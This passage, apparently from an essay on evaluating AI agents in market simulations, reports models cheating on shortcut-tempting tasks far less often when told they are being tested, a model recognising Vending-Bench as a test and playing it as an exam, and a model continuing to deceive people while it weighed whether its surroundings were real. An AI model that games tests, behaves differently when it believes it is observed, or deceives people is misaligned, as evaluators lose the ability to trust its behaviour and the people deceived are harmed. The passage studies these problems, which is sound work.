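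The error can also go the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the previous model's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. These results are tentative, come from a few days' work and don't concern trade, but they suggest that good behaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence about the newest models than about older ones.

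Vending-Bench is now easy to recognise as a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of how Fable 5.2 ran its vending machine in November. The model remembered details from the paper that describes the test, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. The result doesn't show how the model would treat a supplier it believed was real.

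An agent's belief that nobody is real can also be false. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude during cybersecurity tests that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent in that position resembles the frightened resident who mistakes an innocent twin for a murderer. Its mistake may excuse what it does, but the strangers it acts against keep all their rights. Mythos 5 has less of an excuse, because it considered in its reasoning whether its surroundings were real while it continued to deceive people. AISI couldn't determine when, or to what extent, it understood that its surroundings were real.

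Even a perfectly convincing simulation would leave out much of what restrains a real business, such as regulators, lawsuits and customers who tell their friends. Its results also depend on the instructions given to the agents. Fish and colleagues found that innocuous phrases could change prices substantially, so agents that Andon Labs judges only by their bank balance may behave differently from one whose owner also cares about the shop's reputation. The samples are also small, with four games in the newest comparison of models in the Arena.

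Evidence from real markets is only starting to appear. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's staff, without asking anyone to approve a deal or consulting them during a bidding war. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit from them in the real world. In early December 2026, all fifteen businesses on its page were losing money. They had made only twelve sales between them, so few competitors can have lost much trade to them yet.
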